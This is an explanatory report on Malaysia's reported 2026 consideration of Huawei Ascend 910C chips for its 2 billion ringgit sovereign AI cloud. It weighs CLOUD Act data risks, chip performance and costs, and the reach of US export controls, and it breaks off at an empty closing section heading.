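# Malaysia between US and Chinese AI technology: the 2026 decision on Huawei chips

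## What was Malaysia deciding in September 2026?

On September 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning toward Ascend 910C chips from Huawei, a Chinese telecom and electronics company, for a national artificial intelligence (AI) project budgeted at 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). US officials had warned in 2025 that using the chip could violate American export rules, and they were encouraging other governments to build AI systems on American hardware. Malaysia has close economic ties with both the United States and China, so the choice of chips became a matter of foreign policy.

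Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because they were not authorized to speak publicly. In its report, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, they described Malaysia as "seriously evaluating" Huawei hardware as the backbone of the project but could not say how many chips it would buy. The Malaysian Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Digital and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment. A US State Department spokesperson warned on the record against "untrusted suppliers" and called Malaysia an important partner, but did not mention Huawei in the quoted remarks or confirm that Malaysia was considering its chips.

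Other coverage added little independent evidence. The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* said that nothing had been signed and that the outlet had not verified the story itself. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) also relied on Bloomberg and noted that no one had announced a supplier. The specific details in Bloomberg's account, including the model of chip and a planned trip by Malaysian security officials to Washington, count in its favor. But the account still comes from a single news organization, and readers cannot judge the positions and motives of its sources.

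### Chips, data centers and licenses

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. It performs many calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Its accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the design was first used to draw images on screens. Huawei's competing line is called Ascend. In September 2026, its main product was the 910C, and the more advanced Ascend 950 series was still in limited production.

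A national AI system needs many accelerators. A data center houses, powers and cools them, and connects them so they can share the work of a single model. Officials in a ministry would use the system over a network, for example to have a model search or summarize their files. The industry calls computing that people use over a network, without owning the machines, a cloud.

Bloomberg's sources did not indicate how many chips Malaysia was considering. One of Huawei's large systems, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, according to Wang. Malaysia could have been considering one such system or many.

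An export license is US government permission to ship a controlled item out of the United States or from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Since November 2026 BIS has required licenses for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, which gives the US government a direct say over Malaysia's supply from Nvidia. Huawei's chips come from China, so Malaysia doesn't need an American company to sell them. The United States still claims authority over Huawei's 910C under a rule that extends its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment.

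### The sovereign AI project

Anwar Ibrahim, who is both prime minister and finance minister, announced a "sovereign AI cloud" on October 10, 2025, when he presented the 2026 budget. Chee's *Budget 2026* (2025) reported that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the country's communications regulator, was to set it up with an investment of 2 billion ringgit. By comparison, the National AI Office, which coordinates AI policy, was to get nearly 20 million ringgit, about a hundredth as much. In the same speech, Anwar mentioned Microsoft's investment in a new group of data centers in Malaysia, so the plan for a national cloud did not begin as a rejection of American technology companies.

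"Sovereign" here means that Malaysia controls both the machines and the law that applies to them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the system would hold highly sensitive government information, including military and intelligence material. Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil gave a similar account in an interview on October 14, 2026, published in Astro Awani's *Awan AI Berdaulat, Internet lebih luas pacu kedaulatan digital negara*. He said that the laws of some countries made public cloud services unsafe for classified documents. Fahmi didn't name the countries, but Anwar had told university students in April that the US CLOUD Act was not a reasonable law. Under that 2018 act, US courts can order American technology companies to hand over data they hold abroad, including data on servers in Malaysia.

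The reported operator is Telekom Malaysia (TM), a state-linked telecom company. Bloomberg's sources said that the government selected it after a public tender. TM did not respond to Bloomberg, so the report of its selection relies on the same unnamed sources as the rest of the story. The choice would be unsurprising, since Telekom Malaysia's *TM One Cloud Alpha ready to accelerate public sector digital transformation* (2022) describes the company as the only Malaysian provider on the government's panel of cloud suppliers.

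TM's existing equipment does not show which chips it would use. TM is a Huawei partner and runs Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure. But its service for renting out AI computing uses Nvidia chips in TM's own Malaysian data centers, TechNode Global reported when the service began.

By September, Malaysia had reportedly decided who would run the system but not what hardware it would use. Some US officials were frustrated that American companies had not had enough chance to compete. Anwar's government was discussing a second tender that would let Nvidia and others bid more directly, according to sources in Deccan Chronicle's article. If that tender went ahead, it might change any preference the government had for Huawei in September.

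It is less clear who in the government would decide. Fahmi said that MCMC and the Communications Ministry would manage the project. Bloomberg's report mentions questions only to the Ministry of Digital and the Prime Minister's Office, which also oversees the national security council. Officials from that council were due in Washington later in September to discuss the matter. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) also has an interest, because it handles trade policy and Malaysia's own export permits. One person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded the decision as purely commercial, but the plan to send security officials to Washington suggests that at least part of the government was considering more than price and performance.

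### Why the choice drew attention

Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones, according to Bloomberg. That description excludes China's own government, private companies, and any government that has bought such chips without saying so. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government in September, and US officials were preparing a counteroffer, but that contract was still open.

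The money involved is small by industry standards. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. The whole sovereign AI budget is about half of one percent of that. The Next Web argued that the precedent would be worth more to Huawei than the 2 billion ringgit, because the company lacked a government customer willing to be named. That seems right, because other governments could point to a public choice by Malaysia, where Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all do business, and Washington would find it harder to present American hardware as the only serious option.

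US officials also had a longer-term worry that China would come to dominate AI data centers as it had telecom networks. They told their Malaysian counterparts that they were also concerned about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, including information other governments had shared with Malaysia. That concern applies particularly to this project, whose purpose is to handle classified files.

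Malaysia had been close to this point before. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei hardware, but the government began to distance itself a day later (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*). MITI then said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project (Kamil, 2025, *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*). The Next Web described a change in September 2026, writing that the government was "not distancing itself" from the reported plan. But the government had said nothing about the Bloomberg story, and its silence is weak evidence of resolve, because it could have had reason to stay silent whether it had made up its mind or was still bargaining.

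Malaysia signed other agreements that summer with both American and Chinese companies. On July 9, 2026, MCMC and the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum of understanding with IBM on sovereign AI and quantum computing, as IBM (2026) announced. Within days, ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026) reported that the same cyber security agency had signed a memorandum with Huawei, in Anwar's presence, covering cryptography and the use of AI in defense networks. Neither agreement shows which accelerators the government preferred, but the second shows that it was willing to work openly with Huawei in sensitive areas.

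### The position in early December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, news coverage shows no contract for Huawei chips, no announcement of another chip supplier, and no denial by the government, TM or Huawei of the September report. In the October interview, Fahmi said the government was carrying out the project but did not name a supplier.

In the most important later development, Anwar and US President Donald Trump announced on November 18 that their countries intended to cooperate on the sovereign AI cloud. The United States indicated that it meant to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical assistance and training, according to an MCMC statement reported in Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The financing equals about a tenth of Malaysia's budget for the project.

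The Thai business news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, gave a fuller summary of the statement, including its conditions. Malaysia would decide on the system's design, purchasing and operation. The infrastructure and data would stay in the country, under Malaysian law and control. American technology companies could take part if they met Malaysia's procurement, technical and security requirements, and only after the parties had concluded the necessary agreements.

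*‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House statement that the SI Exports Program would supply American AI clouds to Malaysia and the Philippines. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI.) That promise goes further than Malaysia's invitation to take part in a cloud. Until someone publishes a contract, Malaysia's version is the safer guide, because Malaysia runs the procurement.

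The announcement makes a system built mainly on Huawei chips look less likely than it did in September, because it would be odd for Washington to help pay for a project that depended on the chip it had warned the world against. This is only an inference, since MCMC's statement, as Bangkokbiznews summarized it, neither names nor excludes any chip supplier, and American companies could contribute software or services to a system that runs on someone else's hardware.

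Malaysia moved closer to Washington's position on other matters in the same week. CNA reported that on November 18 the government said data centers must comply with the new US chip rules. By November 24 Malaysia was advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Both steps concern commercial data centers and don't commit the government to a supplier for its own project.

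### Timeline, May 2025 to December 2026

- **May 2025:** The United States issues guidance that using Ascend 910C chips could violate its export rules.
- **May 19, 2025:** Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching says that Malaysia will deploy 3,000 units of Huawei AI hardware by 2026.
- **May 20, 2025:** The government distances itself from Teo's announcement.
- **October 10, 2025:** Anwar announces the 2 billion ringgit sovereign AI cloud in the 2026 budget.
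- **October 2025:** Malaysia and the United States sign a reciprocal trade agreement.
- **April 2026:** Anwar criticizes the US CLOUD Act in remarks to university students.
- **July 2026:** Malaysia's cyber security agency signs separate memorandums with IBM and Huawei.
- **September 7, 2026:** Bloomberg reports that Malaysia is leaning toward the Ascend 910C.
- **October 14, 2026:** Fahmi says that work on the sovereign AI cloud is under way.
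- **November 18, 2026:** Anwar and Trump announce planned cooperation on the cloud, with $50 million in US financing.
- **November 18, 2026:** Malaysia says that data centers must comply with the new US chip rules.
- **November 24, 2026:** CNA reports the advice to data center operators to avoid seven blacklisted companies.
- **December 5, 2026:** Malaysia has still not announced a chip supplier.

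## Why would Malaysia choose Huawei chips over Nvidia's?

No Malaysian official has publicly explained a preference for Huawei. The government says it wants a national cloud to keep its secret files out of reach of American courts. That is a good reason not to let an American company run the system, but a much weaker reason to avoid American chips, because a chip seller doesn't normally hold the data its chips process. The case for Huawei therefore depends mostly on price and on freedom from US export licensing.

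### What the CLOUD Act allows

The act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that investigators could not use an American warrant to get them. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains how investigators obtain the contents of an account:

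1. Investigators identify a company that offers communication, storage or computing services and falls under US jurisdiction.
2. They give a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it.
3. If the judge approves the warrant, the company must hand over the data it describes, in any country, as long as the data is in the company's "possession, custody, or control."
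4. If another country's law forbids the disclosure, the US government can narrow its request or ask that country for help under a treaty. If it insists on the warrant, a US court weighs the interests of both countries.
5. The company may tell its customer about the search unless a judge has ordered it not to.

The act gives American companies no right to take data from the countries where they invest, and the Justice Department says that it doesn't permit bulk collection. But at a conference on July 2, 2026, Anwar said that the act gave them the "right to penetrate and get all the data" from those countries, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). When he called the law unreasonable in April, he sounded more resigned than defiant, asking "how does one argue with President Trump?"

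Even the narrower power gives Malaysia reason to worry about military and intelligence files. An American judge would decide whether Malaysia's secrecy laws outweighed an American investigation, and Malaysia might not learn of the search until later. Such an investigation is plausible, because the Justice Department spent years pursuing money stolen from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. The act covers only criminal evidence, but American intelligence agencies work under separate surveillance laws that do not require a criminal case.

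The government's concern about the CLOUD Act predates its reported interest in Huawei's chips for this project. Bernama (2025) reported that Fahmi, the communications minister, cited the act in September 2025 when he said the government was studying a sovereign cloud policy. That was a month before the budget speech and a year before the Bloomberg story, so the government did not invent the argument to justify buying from Huawei.

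Malaysia accepts American cloud providers for ordinary government work but wants a different arrangement for classified work. On April 28, 2026, Anwar said that the sovereign cloud was only for national security matters and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were free to build their own, according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*. Those three companies and TM already hold contracts to supply cloud services to government agencies, which Malaysia's Ministry of Finance announced at the signing.

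### Would Nvidia chips expose the data?

The answer depends on who controls the data. The act does not define control, so Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, looked at how US courts had interpreted the same phrase in other areas of law. They found that courts consider a company's legal rights over the data and its day-to-day handling of it. A court could probably order disclosure from a company with complete control of either kind, but is unlikely to target one with neither.

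If TM bought Nvidia chips and ran them in its own data center with its own staff, Nvidia would have neither kind of control. Nvidia might gain some access if it managed the system remotely or if its engineers worked on machines holding live data, but Malaysia could rule out both in the contract.

If an American company operated the cloud, its daily handling of the files could be enough to bring them within reach of the act, even if Malaysia owned the servers and kept them in the country. Under the cooperation that Anwar and Trump announced in November 2026, American companies could supply hardware to the project without exposing the data to the act. But the White House also promised American AI clouds, and the original problem would return if those companies ran them.

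TM itself could fall under US jurisdiction if it did enough business in the United States. Hemmings and colleagues describe a case from the 1980s in which US courts ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Miami, to produce records from its Caribbean branches. The bank argued that local laws forbade this, but it lost. TM would face the same risk with Huawei chips, because jurisdiction depends on which company runs the service, not on who made its equipment.

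Malaysia's other dealings suggest that the government thinks sovereign AI can include American technology. Its July 2026 memorandum with the American company IBM was about sovereign AI. About three weeks after the 2025 budget speech, Anwar met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the head of YTL Power, a Malaysian company that works with Nvidia. Bernama reported that he congratulated both companies on their progress and said that establishing "our own sovereign AI" was very important. At that point, at least, he saw no conflict between sovereignty and Nvidia chips.

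### Does Huawei equipment carry a similar risk?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. It has no equivalent of the warrant from a judge used in the American procedure. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, particularly whether it could force a Chinese company to weaken products it sells abroad.

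Huawei usually replies that it is a private company owned by its employees, that no government has asked it to build a hidden way into its products, and that it would refuse if asked. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would shut the company down if it ever spied. Outsiders have no good way to test these assurances, because an intelligence service would probably make such a request in secret. A Chinese company also has limited means of resisting its own government.

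The American concern about shared intelligence matters in practice because Malaysia has a defense arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, and the first three are among Washington's closest intelligence partners. If those three distrusted the system, they might share less with Malaysia, even if no one ever found a flaw in it. The State Department spokesperson also warned that authoritarian governments could disrupt or control "untrusted suppliers," according to Deccan Chronicle, which raises the separate danger that a supplier could stop the system from working. In that article, US officials offered no evidence of a flaw in Ascend chips.

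The filing cabinet comparison also applies to Huawei, which would not hold the data if TM ran the machines. But an accelerator works inside a server and depends on low-level software that its maker writes and updates. A malicious update or a dishonest repair engineer could give outsiders access to the system. TM could reduce that risk by disconnecting the system from the internet, testing every update before installing it and using Malaysian staff for repairs. The same precautions would work with Nvidia equipment, though fixes would be slower.

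The choice of operator therefore matters more for keeping secrets than the choice of chip, and Huawei has no clear advantage there. It does have an advantage in supply, because buying from Huawei would avoid the US license requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia, which took effect in November 2026. Malaysian officials had more than a year's notice of the requirement, since the US Commerce Department had drafted such a rule by July 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). If Malaysia bought from Huawei, the US warning about the 910C would still apply, and the country would depend on a single Chinese company for spare parts and software.

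### How the 910C compares with Nvidia's chips

Advisor Perspectives reported that both US officials and Huawei put the Ascend line a generation or more behind Nvidia's. The table compares the Ascend 910C with two widely sold Nvidia chips, the H200 and the newer B200. The figures are approximate and come mostly from the makers' specifications, but the power figures for the two large systems are industry estimates from 2025.

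| | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 780 | 990 | 2,500 |
| Memory per chip (gigabytes) | 128 | 141 | 190 |
| Data read from memory per second (terabytes) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Chips in one closely linked system | 384 | 8 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed of that system (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 8 | 180 |
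| Power use of that system (kilowatts) | 560 | 10 | 145 |

"16-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. AI developers commonly use 16-bit numbers because they are precise enough for most training and take up half as much memory as the 32-bit numbers common in other scientific computing.

Huawei's 910C chip is about a third as fast as Nvidia's B200. Huawei makes up for this by linking many more chips, and its 384-chip system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip system. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, acknowledged that single Ascend chips can't match Nvidia's but said the company's linked systems were the most powerful in the world. But Huawei's system uses almost four times as much electricity as Nvidia's, or about 2.3 times as much for each calculation. That is less of a problem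 in China, where power for data centers is plentiful, than for a buyer with a fixed budget.

Software is a larger obstacle for many buyers. Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to run AI calculations efficiently on its chips. They have been building on it since 2007, so most AI software works on Nvidia chips from the start. Software written for CUDA doesn't run directly on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Engineers have to adapt the code and then find out why some parts are slow or give wrong results. A Chinese technology executive quoted by IEEE ComSoc called the community around CUDA a bigger advantage for Nvidia than its chips. Huawei said in 2025 that it would make CANN open source by the end of that year so that outside programmers could inspect and improve it. It also planned to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year on open-source computing and attracting developers.

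### Running a model and training one

A slower chip can be good enough if the government mostly wants to run existing models. Suppose officials want to search and summarize files with a model of 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take 140 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two 910Cs.

To write each word or piece of a word, the chips have to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters from memory. Two 910Cs can read 6.4 terabytes a second, so they could produce at most about 46 pieces a second for one user. Two H200s could produce at most about 69. Both are faster than most people read. The system can serve many users in one pass through the parameters. Adding more pairs of chips lets it serve more users, and the pairs don't need to communicate with each other.

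Training the same model takes much more computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece of text, or about 6.3 trillion trillion operations for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text. A 384-chip Huawei system running at 40% of its top speed would need about 20 months. To finish sooner, a developer would use thousands of chips, which would have to exchange results constantly and stay synchronized for weeks. One faulty chip or slow connection can delay all the others, and small software errors can spoil the result.

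The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while still working to run the model on Ascend. Huawei has trained its own models on Ascend chips, but its engineers know the hardware far better than TM's would.

It is unclear how much training Malaysia plans to do. *Owning the future* (2025), from the policy institute ISIS Malaysia, describes a sovereign AI cloud as a place to train models as well as store and run them. Training could mean building a large model from scratch or adjusting an existing one with Malay-language text and government documents, which takes a small fraction of the computing. The smaller task seems more likely given the 2 billion ringgit for the whole project, and the 910C would suit it reasonably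 well.

### Could Huawei supply the chips?

Malaysia probably could not have chosen Huawei chips a year earlier. In July 2025 Huawei was offering possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand at most of its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Advisor Perspectives. Bloomberg's sources described the Saudi talks as advanced but knew of no finalized deal anywhere. Huawei was keeping the 910C for Chinese customers and offering foreigners only remote access to machines in China, which would have been useless for a project meant to keep data in Malaysia.

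Huawei's reported production has since grown. A senior US official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when Chinese demand was above a million. IEEE ComSoc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than the US estimate. Part of the gap may be because Huawei's numbers included silicon it already had in stock.

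Much of that stock came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stock would run out within nine months, but that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the main limit on production. Memory was a harder problem. Each accelerator needs stacks of very fast memory chips, and in late 2025 Huawei still relied on a stockpile of foreign ones because China made too few.

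Chinese demand for domestic chips is rising too. In September 2026, DeepSeek was planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data center, according to The Next Web. In December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives. Huawei is an obvious candidate for some of that money.

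Still, even an order of 12,000 chips would be only 2% of the planned output for 2026, and Huawei could find that many for a customer it wanted badly enough. Because the newer Ascend 950 is still scarce, Malaysia would be buying Huawei's older generation, and it would need a promise of spare parts and software updates for years after Huawei had shifted its focus to newer chips.

### What the budget might buy

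A rough estimate of what Malaysia could buy assumes that $247 million, half of the 2 billion ringgit, goes to complete AI systems and the rest to buildings, power supply, storage, software and staff. It uses 2025 press estimates of about $8 million for Huawei's 384-chip system and $3 million for Nvidia's 72-chip one. Actual prices in 2026 could be quite different, and neither company has published an offer to Malaysia.

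With those assumptions, Malaysia could buy either 30 Huawei systems, with a total of 11,520 chips, or 82 Nvidia systems, with a total of 5,904. Together, the Nvidia systems would be about 64% faster and would use about 12 megawatts of power, compared with 17 for the Huawei systems. The Huawei systems would have about 30% more memory in total, which helps when many people use large models at once. If each Nvidia system cost $4 million instead of $3 million, Malaysia could buy fewer of them, but together they would still be about a fifth faster than the Huawei systems.

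A smaller purchase is also possible. The 3,000 Huawei units that the deputy minister announced in May 2025 would fill about eight systems, which would cost about $64 million, or 13% of the budget.

At these prices, Huawei is the more expensive choice. It would have to cut the price of its system from $8 million to about $5 million to match Nvidia on speed per dollar, and Malaysia would still pay more for electricity. Huawei might well offer such a discount or generous credit to win a government customer willing to be named publicly.

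Huawei has some advantage because TM already uses its equipment. TM's cloud staff know Huawei's servers and support teams, and new Huawei machines might fit more easily into the existing systems. But ordinary cloud servers are not accelerators, and staff don't learn to adapt AI software to CANN by running them. The staff most relevant to this project run TM's Nvidia-based AI service and have probably been working with CUDA.

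At the list prices outsiders have estimated, a buyer who cared only about cost and performance would choose Nvidia. That makes it hard to accept one person's claim to Bloomberg that the government regarded the decision as "purely commercial." A commercial case for Huawei would need a large discount, or a belief that American supply was unreliable enough to justify paying more for slower chips.

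## What did the United States warn, and does the warning bind Malaysia?

Buying from Huawei would avoid the US license requirement but not the May 2025 BIS warning about Ascend chips. That warning has no force in Malaysian law, and an American court would have trouble punishing a Malaysian ministry. TM is at greater risk because the US government could block its access to American technology without going to court.

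### The guidance of May 13, 2025

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists three Huawei chips as examples, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The warning covers any Chinese company's chip above a set level of computing power, so it also applies to models that Huawei announced later.

BIS presumes that the companies that designed and made these chips broke US export rules, unless they had its permission. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of such a breach from dealing in the goods, including selling, financing, ordering, buying, storing, using, transporting or servicing them. BIS made one exception, for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

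The guidance's main legal effect was to make ignorance a poor defense under an existing rule. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that "knowledge" under the prohibition includes awareness of a high probability that someone broke the rules. Lichtenbaum argues that BIS gave the whole industry that awareness by publishing its view. Malaysia could hardly claim not to know, since US officials have raised the matter directly with its government.

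BIS had used the same method against Russia in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown there in breach of US controls. The list put any company that serviced or refueled those aircraft at risk. But BIS identified the aircraft individually, while its presumption about Ascend chips covers whole product lines.

BIS's original press release on the guidance stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025) reported the next day. Within a week, BIS had changed the sentence. The later version of its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) refers only to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, which warns that use might be illegal instead of stating that it is. The change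 did not narrow the geographic reach, because the guidance still addresses "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad."

### Is the 910C powerful enough to be covered?

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, one takes the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. The Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

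780 × 16 = 12,480

The most tightly controlled category begins at 4,800, so the 910C scores 2.6 times the threshold. The chip is two large pieces of silicon joined together, and even one alone would score 6,240.

Multiplying by bit length stops a chipmaker from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed for a different kind of calculation. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the two scores are about the same. The table gives approximate scores based on the makers' published speeds.

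| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 16 | 12,480 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 | 8.3 |

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, is just above the threshold. Huawei would have to sell Malaysia a much weaker chip to get below it, and a second test covers some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. The threshold applies to each chip, so the rule would cover even a small order.

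### How US law reaches a Chinese chip

BIS's argument has five steps:

1. Huawei and its manufacturers use American technology. American companies sell the leading chip-design software and many of the machines that build up, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.
2. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign goods that depend on that technology. One version covers advanced chips going to China or to companies with headquarters there, along with the design files that a factory needs to make them.
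3. Another version covers goods involving particular companies on the Entity List, the US list of organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license. BIS put Huawei on the list in 2019 and tightened the rule for it in 2020.
4. Someone therefore probably needed a US license when Huawei sent its design to the factory, and again when the factory sent back the finished chips. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS generally does not grant licenses for advanced chips going to China, so it presumes that nobody had one.
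5. General Prohibition 10 then applies to anyone who knowingly deals in the chips, including a buyer in a third country.

The last step resembles the law on stolen goods, under which a buyer can be guilty of handling property someone else stole. In both, the case against the buyer fails if the original offense never happened.

That makes the fourth step the easiest to dispute. BIS wrote that the chips were "likely" subject to its rules and "may have been" produced in violation of them, but it did not trace any particular batch. It advised buyers to ask their supplier for proof of a license. A buyer could in theory overcome the presumption with such proof, but Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) calls that difficult in practice.

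The American case is strongest for 910Cs that contain silicon from Huawei's TSMC stockpile, because TSMC relies heavily on American machines and Huawei reportedly got the silicon through another Chinese company. SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, also uses American equipment. If Huawei one day designed and made Ascend chips without any American software or machines, the foreign direct product rule would no longer apply to them.

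### Does the rule claim to cover a Malaysian buyer?

The warning does bind Malaysia. Crowell & Moring, an American law firm, reads the guidance as covering people and companies outside the United States even if they have no other connection with the country. The prohibition includes ordering, buying, storing and using the chips, all of which TM would do. The export regulations also define "person" to include governments and their agencies, so a ministry isn't exempt just because it is part of a state.

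The prohibition could apply even to the tender. Lichtenbaum notes that a related regulation forbids negotiating to facilitate the banned acts. Read literally, this could make discussing a purchase with Huawei a violation before anyone signed a contract, though BIS seems very unlikely to bring a case over talks alone.

BIS can authorize transactions that would otherwise be illegal. Its usual license exceptions don't apply to these chips, according to Crowell & Moring, so a buyer would need a separate waiver. No report says that the Malaysian officials due in Washington in September 2026 intended to ask for one.

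The American rule is not part of Malaysian law. Malaysia's export-control act covers goods leaving or passing through the country and does not ban the use of Ascend chips at home. But Malaysia promised in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States to align with some American controls, which could give Washington a separate argument.

### Could the United States punish TM or a ministry?

For a willful violation, US law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused deliberately broke the law and bring them before an American court. The United States and Malaysia have an extradition treaty, but it generally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. Malaysia would have little reason to hand over a TM executive for carrying out a government contract.

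Executives who travel would run a greater risk. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Washington's request, and she spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver. That case concerned alleged false statements to a bank about business in Iran, a more conventional crime than using a chip.

TM's ties to the state would not necessarily protect it. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that the US law on foreign states' immunity did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from prosecution over sanctions on Iran. An appeals court rejected the bank's remaining claim to immunity in 2024. A ministry carrying out a government function, such as protecting intelligence files, would have a much stronger claim to immunity than a company doing business.

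BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial, up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If TM spent half of the project's budget, $247 million, on Huawei systems, the maximum fine would equal the entire budget, $494 million. But BIS could collect only if TM had assets or business in the United States, because Malaysian courts, like others in the common-law tradition, generally won't enforce another government's penalties.

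### What could hurt TM in practice?

Washington's most powerful tool is its control over what TM can buy. BIS could deny the company export privileges, which would bar it from transactions in goods that fall under US export rules. It could also put TM on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get licenses to sell it those goods, and BIS could refuse to grant them. Either measure could seriously harm TM because its AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

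BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List without proving that it broke the law. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS may list a company for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, so legal doubts about the Ascend presumption would give TM little protection. The firm compares the threat of listing to a secondary sanction, which punishes outsiders for doing business with a target.

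Other companies tend to react quickly to a listing. According to *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026), Malaysia advised data centers about seven blacklisted companies in November 2026, just after Washington had listed them. TM would be much harder to list, because it is a national telecom company and a listing would damage relations with the whole government. Washington would also risk pushing TM to buy even more from Huawei. The threat is real, but the United States would probably try almost everything else first.

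The guidance could cause trouble for TM even if TM is never penalized, because its suppliers also have to worry about it. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that they would treat most activities connected with these chips as possible violations, including exporting a part that another company will put into an Ascend server and updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum thinks the legal basis for this is unclear, since a company that sells an ordinary server part is arguably not using or servicing the Huawei chip. But a supplier may decide that one Malaysian contract is not worth the legal risk.

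The prohibition also covers financing, so an international bank might refuse to lend for the purchase. TM might have to build the system almost entirely with Chinese equipment, open-source software and local money.

BIS's broad reading also affects the cooperation that Anwar and Trump announced in November 2026. If the national cloud ran partly on Huawei chips, American companies would have to avoid the Ascend machines or get permission from BIS.

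### Objections to the American claim

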